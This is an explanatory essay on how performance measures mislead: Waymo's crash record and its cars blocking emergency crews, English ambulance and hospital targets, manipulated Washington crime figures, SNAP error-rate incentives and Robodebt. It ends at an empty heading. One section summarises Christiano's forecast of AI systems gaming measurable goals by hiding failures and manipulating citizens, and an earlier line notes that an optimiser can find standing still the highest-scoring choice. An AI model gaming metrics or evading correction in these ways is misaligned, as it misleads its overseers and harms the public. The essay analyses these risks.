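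Researchers also depend on what companies write about their own crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. When Jang used a language model to analyze the companies' written accounts of those crashes, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed recent crashes and found that other drivers had made serious mistakes in many of them. Waymo's own mistakes were "almost always mistakes of excessive caution", such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

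### The power cut of 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major roads. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that its choice is the safest, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked during smaller outages.

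This time many cars sent requests at once, creating a backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith describes cars that appeared to have stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, some of them blocking other robotaxis. Waymo acknowledges that slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. As city officials urged residents to stay off the roads, the company suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

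A small shortage of staff can produce a long queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote employees can answer 20 requests a minute and 22 arrive. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and each new request takes six minutes to reach the front. The waiting cars obstruct others, which may then need help too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays escalate. If the power failure had also cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. US senator Ed Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, because companies' standards and qualifications for remote employees vary widely.

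Asking for confirmation probably makes a single crossing safer. But when a whole fleet asks at once, it causes harm, mainly to people who are not Waymo's passengers. This harm may not raise the crash rate, because a stationary car seldom hits anyone. For the same reason, a heavy enough penalty for crashing can make standing still an optimiser's highest-scoring choice.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which shows that the system often worked. But judging the day as a whole also requires knowing how many cars got stuck, for how long, and how many people they held up. Waymo's account includes none of these numbers.

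The company's main remedy was an update that tells the cars about regional power cuts, so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters. The update makes the cars somewhat less cautious in order to reduce traffic jams. That is probably a good trade, but someone who looked only at crashes would see no reason to make it.

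The industry's standard for levels of automation uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that this definition needs a minimum standard. A car that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not arguably should not be classed as able to handle its own failures.

An update about power cuts also does little to prevent jams with other causes. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that robotaxis blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave, and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks. A crowd that size would have caused delays anyway, so Waymo's cars were not responsible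 for the whole wait.

### Blocked ambulances

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during the response to a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (Machine Herald, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases where police officers or firefighters had to drive a Waymo out of the way themselves. One was during the Austin shooting and another during a wildfire evacuation on a California highway.

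Emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin complained to NHTSA in a private meeting about cars that freeze, block stations and ignore hand signals, according to AI Directory. On 8 July, NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the letter's examples, which include cars that drove into active emergency scenes and cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", which treats it as a defect in the product.

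Journalists reported the widest search for such incidents. In June 2026, CNN (2026) reported that an analysis of emergency calls, police reports and city council meetings had found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars created potential danger. In some of them, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), cars entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or drove into flooded streets. San Francisco police told CNN that they are often called out to stalled cars. Waymo's staff have also asked emergency services to check on passengers who would not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. The public pays for this work, and Smith describes first responders in the two cities as "effectively subsidizing" the technology.

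Waymo replied that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it has cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half. The first point is correct, though limited. Waymo completes more than half a million rides a week, or at least 26 million a year at that pace, so even 1,000 incidents a year would be one in 26,000 rides.

But nobody knows the true number. CNN notes that federal and state rules do not require Waymo to keep a full record of near misses and similar problems, so CNN's journalists could find only what someone had reported. The number of rides is also a poor denominator for harm to people who are not riding, because a car on a single ride can delay help for a whole neighbourhood by stopping in front of a fire station.

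On the other hand, critics of Waymo rarely compare it with human drivers, who also double-park, block junctions and drive into floods. If human taxi drivers obstruct ambulances as often per mile, Waymo has not made matters worse. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice about crashes, but it is difficult to follow for obstruction because no comparable data is available.

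### Fines, reports and a freeway ban

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver. Because these cars have none, California rules in force since July 2026 let police issue citations to the companies. That month, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a city supervisor wanted fines for cars that interfere with emergency operations. SFist adds that officials in Los Angeles support penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews.

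Fines give companies a reason to prevent obstruction, but only obstruction that an officer sees and writes up. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses to regulators. This would have produced better information than fines do, but the bill failed to advance.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department had already imposed one restriction after similar events in May, but the problem came back despite changes Waymo made. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard, and the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. After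 the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in all its other markets.

The department would not have gotten this warning from Waymo's published crash comparison, because the comparison's human benchmark covers only surface streets and driving into a work zone counts as a crash only if the car hits something. The ban also protects road workers by reducing their exposure to Waymo cars, but passengers lose the freeway service, and the effect on their safety depends on how they travel instead.

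### Is the net effect still good?

The evidence supports only the claim that a safety record can improve while harms fall on people it doesn't cover. This would be proxy failure only if those harms were larger than the benefit. The evidence doesn't show that Waymo trains its cars on crash counts alone. The company says it approves new software through a broader safety assessment before release, and a taxi firm has obvious commercial reasons not to strand its passengers.

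Ordinary traffic delays seem unlikely to outweigh the safety benefit. If avoiding a serious crash is worth $1 million and an hour of someone's time is worth $20, then avoiding 55 serious crashes, as Waymo did, is worth $55 million, or 2.75 million hours of delay. If the Fourth of July jam had delayed 10,000 people by three hours each, it would take about ninety such evenings to cancel that benefit, even ignoring the nearly 800 less serious injury crashes that Waymo also avoided.

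Crash counts don't include deaths caused by delaying ambulances. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, four such deaths would outweigh the 55 serious crashes. It would take ten if the less serious crashes were also counted, at $100,000 each. Only deaths that human drivers in the same places would not have caused count toward these totals. A two-minute delay could kill one patient and make no difference to another, and a crash report can't show which happened.

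Teoh and colleagues also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis put more vehicles on the road. If a robotaxi has 0.32 times the crash rate of a human driver, as their figures suggest, total crashes fall only if every 100 robotaxi miles replace more than about 32 miles of human driving. A robotaxi that replaces a private car trip and then drives the same distance empty to its next passenger replaces 50 miles per 100, so total crashes would still fall. A robotaxi that mostly attracts people who would have walked or taken the bus may replace too little driving to reduce crashes.

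Better data could settle much of this. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month, location and type of operation. Only Waymo now publishes these figures in usable form. Regulators would also need to know how many miles were driven with a passenger, and how those passengers would otherwise have travelled.

A useful companion measure for obstruction would be the minutes that stationary cars block a live lane per million miles, with a separate count of delayed emergency vehicles. The company should already know where its cars stop and for how long, and dispatchers could match those stops against ambulance arrival times. Comparable figures for human drivers are harder to get, because nobody logs how long a double-parked delivery van blocks the road.

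## What happened when police and emergency care were judged by numbers?

Crash records don't include ambulance delays, but ambulance services record their own journey times. In the early 2000s the British government began to judge ambulance services in England by these times, and hospitals there by how long patients spent in emergency departments. Some staff met the targets by altering records or by making patients wait in places where the wait wasn't timed. Even so, the hospital target seems to have saved thousands of lives a year.

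### The eight-minute ambulance target

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies (*Category A* calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. The government then made the target count heavily towards its annual *star ratings* of health service organisations. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst ambulance service reported reaching nearly 70% of these calls in time.

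*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how much of this improvement was real. If a service records times honestly, the number of calls at each response time should fall unevenly as the times get longer. At some services it jumped at eight minutes instead, which strongly suggests that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. Health service inspectors found "corrected" times in a third of ambulance services.

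A fixed time limit makes it tempting to change records because a few of them can decide the result. In an invented example, a service answers 1,000 calls and reaches 730 within eight minutes and another 40 during the ninth minute. Recording 20 of those 40 as reached within eight minutes raises the service's score from 73% to 75% without getting help to any patient sooner.

Ambulance services could also improve their figures without changing recorded times. The share of emergency calls they classed as Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so they disagreed about what was life-threatening. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases in Category A. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns. This would raise the overall percentage by getting ambulances to most callers faster, but rural callers would wait longer.

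Hospitals were also given a target that emergency patients should spend no more than four hours in the department. Time spent waiting in an ambulance did not count, so some hospitals left patients queueing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Those ambulances could not answer other calls. Bevan and Hood point to a 2004 newspaper story that linked a teenage boy's death to a two-hour ambulance delay. Another target required hospitals to have patients who needed admission in a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

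The clearest harm came from a waiting-time target for new eye patients. A major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The hospital's clinical incident forms revealed the harm, although they weren't designed to monitor the target's side effects.

Most of these practices came to light piecemeal, through inspections, surveys by the doctors' union and a parliamentary inquiry. Nobody systematically audited the figures, although the organisations supplied much of the data behind their own ratings. In 2002, public auditors spot-checked the waiting lists of 41 hospital organisations and found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department,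 but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

This evidence shows that many organisations manipulated their figures, but not how much of the reported improvement was false, and Bevan and Hood decline to estimate it. Their best evidence of real progress comes from comparing waits for planned hospital admissions in England with those in the rest of the United Kingdom, which did not use star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. An official inquiry had found that nine English hospital organisations improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records. That seems too few to explain the difference between the countries,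 though auditors may have missed others.

### How the four-hour target saved lives

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency visit. Hospitals installed software that changed the colour of a patient's name on the screen as the four-hour limit approached, and one medical student complained that staff referred to patients "by their time".

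Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tested the reasonable expectation that the waiting-time target would worsen care. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. They could not compare patients before and after the target began, because there are no systematic data on waiting times from before 2004. They also had no unaffected hospitals for comparison, because the target applied to all of England.

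The researchers instead used the bunching of patients around the four-hour limit. A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph well away from the limit, below three hours and above six hours and forty minutes, to estimate how many patients would have left at each time if the limit had not mattered. Compared with this curve, the surplus before four hours and the shortfall after it show how many patients left earlier because of the target.

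Comparing death rates also requires adjusting for how sick the patients are. Patients who stay longer are often sicker, so getting some of them out sooner can raise the death rate among those who leave just before the limit, even if the target doesn't affect anyone's health. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the target 2% of patients who leave in their fourth hour would die within a month, and 4% of those who leave later. If the target turns the fourth-hour group into an even mix of the two, 3% of the group would die if the target had no effect on health. If only 2.6% die, the target has prevented four deaths per 1,000 patients in that group.

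Gruber and colleagues made this calculation for several outcomes. The changes in the table apply to patients whose care the target affected.

| Outcome | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the emergency department | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Chance of admission to hospital | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Cost of care over 30 days | +$129 | about +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
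| Deaths within a year | about −0.3 percentage points | −3% |

The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the same estimates for waiting time and 30-day deaths. The researchers calculate that in 2012/13 alone, 17,800 patients survived for at least 30 days because of the target.

The target still distorted medical decisions. Hospitals seem to have admitted many of the extra patients mainly to meet the target, because the researchers found no significant rise in procedures or in days spent in hospital. The government paid for these admissions, and other patients may have suffered because fewer beds were available. If each person saved lived for only one more year, the cost was about $43,000 per year of life. That is well below the $100,000 the researchers cite as a typical American benchmark, and just above the British range of $28,000 to $42,000.

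Gruber and colleagues found evidence that the target saved lives through faster care rather than extra hospital admissions. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, it cut waiting times most for the most severe conditions but did not increase admissions more for them than for milder ones. Deaths also fell most among the severe cases. On days when the wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on quieter days but saved about as many lives. Deaths from strokes and respiratory disease fell, while deaths from cancer, where an hour's delay should matter less, did not change significantly.

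The method assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were similar to those who still stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried the healthiest patients, the target would appear to save lives that were never at risk. The two groups were about the same age and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, so any resulting bias probably makes the estimated benefit too small. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose whom to hurry, since a typical department had only three or four patients close to the limit at any time.

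False records are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers checked the last digits of waiting times for suspicious patterns and concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1% of the times. Falsifying waiting times also would not lower the death rate.

A more serious limitation is that the data begin when a patient enters the department, so they omit anyone who dies at home because the nearest ambulance is queueing outside a hospital. Such delays would cancel the benefit only if they killed people on a similar scale, and nothing in Bevan and Hood's account suggests that they did. The study also estimates only the short-term effect of the four-hour limit, with staffing and technology held constant, not the full effect of everything hospitals changed after 2004.

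Later research also suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived. This is a correlation, and a chaotic department may also harm patients in other ways, but it fits Gruber and colleagues' explanation.

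The four-hour target was therefore a fairly good proxy for emergency patients' health, even though staff sometimes met it in absurd ways. A hospital that admitted a patient at three hours and fifty-five minutes to avoid a fine usually gave that patient faster care. The eye hospital's target, by contrast, rewarded it for taking appointments away from people who needed them more.

### Recorded crime in Washington

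Police forces use performance figures in much the same way. In the early 1990s the New York police developed CompStat, a system in which senior officers use up-to-date crime figures to decide where to send patrols and to hold local commanders to account. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began to adopt parts of it in 2002, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). CompStat depends on accurate figures but gives commanders a reason to want low ones. Whistleblowers in New York raised concerns about manipulated crime figures, and the force commissioned an independent review, which reported in 2013.

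In Washington, police commanders were under pressure to lower a daily public count of nine types of serious crime. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), which the committee's Republican staff wrote, draws on interviews with eight commanders, one of them suspended. One commander described the pressure to bring down crime statistics as "extreme". Commanders said they expected the police chief, Pamela Smith, to berate them at briefings if the count rose, and some said they had seen colleagues lose their posts after bad news. They also testified that superiors had told them to record some crimes as lesser offences that the public count leaves out.

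One commander reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is included in the public crime figures. A superior called back to say that it was endangerment with a firearm, which is not included. The lesser offence may fit some shootings better, but under the chief's system, senior officers learned of crimes that would affect the figures before anyone recorded them, and they had a reason to prefer the lesser offence.

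Downgrading crimes gives the public a false impression of safety without preventing any crime, and it may lead the police to send patrols to the wrong places. The committee also says the approval process took time away from investigating crimes.

Pressure to make more stops or arrests does a different kind of damage. If an officer stops someone without good reason, just to reach a quota, the record is accurate but the person stopped is harmed. The Inspector General examined how the Washington police recorded crimes, not whom they stopped, so the inspection can't show whether pressure for good figures also led to unjustified stops.

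Whistleblowers helped bring the Washington allegations to light. The department had also settled a legal claim that senior officials falsified statistics, according to the House Oversight Committee's announcement of its investigation (2025). The committee began its investigation in August 2025, the same month President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency and took control of the city's police. Opponents of the takeover argued that crime was already falling, so both parties had a political interest in whether the figures were right. Smith announced her resignation in December but said the investigation played no part in it, according to WTOP's *DC police chief accused of manipulating crime data*. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) welcomed reports that several police officials had received termination notices over the manipulation of crime data.

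The Inspector General's report followed in July. It describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the department's controls on crime data between 2015 and 2025. In about 2013, the department had closed the independent unit that checked crime reports, and it never replaced the unit.

An honest mistake could lower the crime count just as deliberate misrecording could. In August 2025, a police supervisor who believed that three emergency calls concerned the same event told a dispatcher to log them under one number. The calls were about three separate burglaries. The dispatcher asked for clarification and the police recorded the burglaries correctly, but two of them could easily have been left out of the official count.

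The evidence of pressure and missing checks is much stronger than the evidence of how large the error was. Eight commanders can testify that superiors told them to downgrade crimes, but they cannot say how many crimes the whole department downgraded. The Inspector General did not try to establish whether past figures were accurate. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, notes that the report did not indicate fraud or intent.

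Comparing the city's figures with federal ones doesn't settle the question either, because the city and the FBI use different rules. For 2025, the city's database shows 126 homicides and the FBI's shows 116, and the Inspector General considers both correct. If someone uses pepper spray in an assault, the city may record it as a simple assault, while the FBI's rules require it to be recorded as aggravated.

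Crime may well have fallen even if the police exaggerated the fall. In their reply to the Republican report, House Oversight Democrats say that every commander testified to a sustained decrease in crime, so the people who described the manipulation also believed that the improvement was at least partly real. This is weak evidence that the management style caused the fall, because crime can fall for many reasons, and some commanders told the committee that the federal officers who arrived in August 2025 had helped. Gruber and colleagues could separate the effect of the hospital target from other changes because the target had a sharp limit at four hours. The Washington evidence offers no comparable way to isolate the effect of the pressure on commanders.

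The police department has accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations and is creating an office to check its data. But it did not agree to let the new reviewers examine how the city's emergency call centre first classifies calls, and the Inspector General has asked it to reconsider. Comparing calls with police reports would make a good companion measure, because people who call for help have no stake in the crime figures. If police reports of shootings fell while calls about gunfire did not, someone could investigate.

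### A forecast about automated policing

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasts "reducing reported crimes" with "actually preventing crime" in *What failure looks like* (2019). Reported crimes are easy to count over a short period, so an optimiser can try many strategies and keep whichever lowers the number. Preventing crime is harder to learn by trial and error because people can't easily tell which attempts worked. Christiano argues that institutions already favour goals they can measure, and that machine learning will strengthen this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

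Christiano predicts that law enforcement will reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. He expects that people will notice such problems and correct the measures for a while. Later, the systems will become too complex for people to correct without relying on similar systems, which will also pursue something easy to measure.

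This forecast describes what happens if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the post's comments, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The English and Washington cases support the early part of Christiano's forecast, since people found ways to improve the figures without AI. The later part is more speculative. In both places the truth came out because managers could not control some of the evidence, such as a patient survey or a commander's testimony. For the whole forecast to come true, automated systems would have to suppress such evidence too.

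## What happens when aid is managed by caseload, error rate or cost?

The English hospital figures covered only people who had reached a hospital. Welfare offices decide who gets help, and the people they wrongly turn away are much harder to count.

An aid office has to judge whether a family can afford food, using payslips, rent receipts and the family's own account, any of which may be out of date within a month. But it knows exactly how many people it pays (its *caseload*) and how much it spends, and auditors can check the file on any payment for mistakes. A refusal leaves fewer records, and someone who gives up halfway through the form may leave none. An office under pressure to lower its caseload, spending or errors can therefore do so by turning away people who qualify, and the harm will barely show in its records.

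A caseload is as ambiguous as a count of road deaths, because it falls both when people find work and when nobody answers applicants' calls. "We lifted 3.3 million Americans off of food stamps," President Trump said, as quoted by ProPublica. That figure doesn't measure how many of them still needed the help.

### How the United States counts mistakes in food aid

Food stamps are now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). More than one in ten Americans receive them, and the average household gets $344 a month. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, but the states decide who qualifies and for how much. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, grades the states on a *payment error rate*.

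USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains the procedure. Each month, state reviewers take a sample of households that receive benefits, check their circumstances through documents and interviews, and work out what each should have received. The states review about 50,000 cases a year between them, and USDA checks about half of those again. Small mistakes don't count. The threshold was $57 in fiscal year 2025 and rose to $58 for 2026, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Error Tolerance Threshold for FY 2026* (2025). In simplified form,

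payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits paid

The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that pays one family $100 too much and another $100 too little has made $200 of errors. In fiscal year 2025, overpayments came to 9.28% of benefits and underpayments to 1.33%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a think tank that campaigns against cuts to food aid. USDA says the rate does not measure fraud and most errors are unintentional. A typical error occurs when a client forgets to report a change in income.

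The sample contains only households that receive benefits, so a family that the state wrongly refuses does not add to the error rate.

USDA checks refusals separately from payment errors. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5% of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits in fiscal year 2023 had at least one fault. Many of the faults were unclear or late letters, but in 17% of cases the decision itself was wrong. CLASP (2023), an anti-poverty organisation, calls this measure far less rigorous than the payment error rate and notes that USDA does not calculate how much the refused households should have received.

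Even the 17% is hard to interpret. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, reviewers check the state's stated reason for a refusal, mainly against the case file. If the file shows that a mother missed her interview, the refusal can pass as valid even though she would have qualified. If a reviewer can't confirm the stated reason, the refusal is marked invalid, but the family may still have been ineligible. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one applicant in three fails because they don't get through the process, not because the state found them ineligible. Some of them may not have qualified anyway.

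### A law that puts a price on the error rate

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), passed in July, requires states to start paying part of the cost of benefits in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. A state's share rises with its payment error rate but is unaffected by wrongful refusals. A state with an error rate below 6% pays nothing. From 6% it pays 5% of the cost, from 8% it pays 10%, and from 10% it pays 15%.

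In Arizona, where benefits cost about $2 billion a year, each step changes the state's bill by about $100 million, more than the $70 million the state was spending to run the programme. Cutting the error rate from 10.0% to 9.9% would save that $100 million. States also had to act fast. They can choose between their 2025 and 2026 error rates for the first bill, but the second bill depends on the 2026 rate alone, and fiscal year 2026 began less than three months after the law passed. The same law halves the federal contribution to states' administrative costs from fiscal year 2027, so states will have less money for the staff who could make payments more accurate.

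At the top of the scale the incentive runs backwards. A state whose rate is at least 13.33% gets a delay before it has to pay anything. Seven states qualified on their 2025 rates, according to APHSA, an association of state welfare agencies, while ten were below 6% and another 36 may have to pay. (APHSA's total includes the District of Columbia and two territories.)

A hypothetical example shows the cheapest way for a state to avoid the bill. The state pays $300 a month to each of 100,000 households, all of which qualify for help. Errors amount to 5% of the money paid to the 80,000 households with steady incomes, and 25% of the money paid to the 20,000 whose incomes change from week to week because they drive taxis or work shifts. The state has three options: demand enough paperwork that half the households with changeable incomes drop out, demand enough that all of them do, or hire staff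 to update their files, which would cut their error rate from 25% to 9%.

| Option | Households | Benefits a month | Errors a month | Error rate | State's share a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100,000 | $30 million | $2.7 million | 9.0% | $3.0 million |
| Lose half of the changeable incomes | 90,000 | $27 million | $1.95 million | 7.2% | $1.35 million |
| Lose all of them | 80,000 | $24 million | $1.2 million | 5.0% | $0 |
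| Hire staff | 100,000 | $30 million | $1.74 million | 5.8% | $0 |

The error rate is lowest when the program loses all the households with changeable incomes, but payments to the remaining families are no more accurate than before. The walking ban improved the invented town's deaths per trip in the same way, by removing the riskiest trips from the average. Hiring staff also brings the state's share to zero, without anyone losing their food, but the state has to pay the staff.

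Parke Wilde, a food economist at Tufts University, told ProPublica that states trying to reduce their errors will be tempted to drop working families, whose incomes are often harder to assess.

### Has it happened?

SNAP enrolment fell from 42.2 million in May 2025 to 36.6 million in May 2026 (Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler, 2026, *Food stamp enrollment plunges*). It was just under 36.1 million in July, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses*.

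Several other things were pushing enrolment down. The 2025 law extended work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose children are all 14 or older, and it made many lawful immigrants ineligible. The head of a Florida food bank told Mulvihill and colleagues that some immigrants who still qualify are afraid to claim. Enrolment had also been falling since October 2024, when it stood at 43.3 million, and Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation expects some natural decline after the pandemic. But the decline sped up, from about 160,000 people a month over the seven months before May 2025 to about 470,000 a month over the next twelve. At the earlier pace, the year's loss would have been 1.9 million people instead of 5.6 million. An improving economy is an unlikely cause, since unemployment stayed at about 4%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities'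 *SNAP Tracker*.

The Center blames the cost shift for much of the rest. The Congressional Budget Office forecast an average of 39.3 million people in fiscal year 2026, assuming that the cost shift would have no effect before 2028. The actual average is on course to be about 37.6 million. The Center also stresses that about 2 million of those who left are children, whom the law was not meant to remove, though the law's immigration rules exclude some. This fits the suspicion that states are turning away eligible people, but forecasters could also have underestimated the effect of the work rules or the fear. In May the Center itself called the main causes uncertain in *Sharp Drop in Number of Children Receiving SNAP Food Assistance*.

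Arizona provides the best evidence. Its enrolment fell by 54% between July 2025 and May 2026, by far the largest drop in the country. The state's welfare agency told ProPublica that it was concentrating on its error rate, and the governor's press secretary spoke of "difficult but necessary steps" to reduce it. KJZZ (2026), a Phoenix radio station, reported that the agency began to require telephone interviews, although applicants struggled to reach anyone by phone. After weeks of calling and getting a recorded message, Charisma Garcia, a mother of two, queued at an office before sunrise. A guard told her that the office did no interviews in person, and she went to a food bank.

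The timing also suggests that the work rules were not the main cause. They could not have cut anyone off before November 2025, according to the Arizona Agenda, a local newsletter, and enrolment was already falling by then. One state senator attributed the decline to the discovery of massive fraud, but the libertarian Cato Institute notes that the agency itself does not claim this.

Meanwhile, Arizona's error rate fell from 11.42% in October and November 2024 to 6.67% in the same months of 2025, according to preliminary state figures that North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, has published. If the lower rate lasted, it would cut Arizona's share of costs from 15% to 5%. Some of the improvement may be real, because extra checks catch mistakes.

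Arizona's application-processing staff had also fallen from 1,370 to 880 in a year, mostly because a federal grant ran out. By December 2025 the state had 54,000 applications waiting, 18,000 for more than 30 days. The staff shortage alone would have kept eligible people out, so the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the error-rate target. Either way, many of the people missing from the rolls probably still qualified. A state spokesman acknowledged "real barriers for applicants". Enrolment partly recovered after the agency hired more staff and let people submit documents online, but by July 2026 it was still 45% below its level a year earlier.

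The figures on refusals are less clear. NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) compares October to March with the same months a year earlier. The share of refusals with a fault rose from 34% to 43% in Arizona. It also rose in Florida, Georgia and Louisiana, where enrolment fell by more than 20%, but it dropped in Nevada, which had a similar fall. Nationally, the share fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, but the number of faulty decisions still rose if states refused or cut off over 11% more households than before.

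### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also hurt people whose incomes varied, by demanding money back from them. In its 2015 budget, the Australian government promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years, partly by recovering overpaid welfare. Staff had long compared claimants' reports with their tax records and then checked payslips or contacted employers, but they handled only about 20,000 cases a year. The new system automated the work, and by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

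Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office recorded income over longer periods, often a whole year. If the claimant didn't explain the difference, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. This is harmless for someone with a steady wage, but it can create a false debt for someone whose income changes. Suppose an invented claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit for the other half. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, averaging makes it look as if the claimant earned A$1,000 every fortnight and was entitled to only A$50 of benefit. The system then bills the claimant 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although they owe nothing. To dispute the debt, the claimant may have to find payslips from years ago.

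When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had been overpaid, but the government could not tell from an average who they were or how much they owed. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

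In late 2014, before the launch, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the department's policy staff also objected. The commission found that the proposal that reached the cabinet still said no new legislation was necessary. It concluded that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging until November 2019.

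A small trial that checked the averaged debts against payslips would have exposed the problem for far less money. Amsterdam later tested a welfare-fraud model on real applicants before deciding whether to adopt it. But Australian officials had been told about the flaw and went ahead, so more evidence probably wouldn't have stopped them.

By the commission's figures, Robodebt cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Debts counted towards the savings target as soon as the system raised them, even if the person owed nothing, and the government later had to refund the money.

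### Predicted cost as a stand-in for sickness

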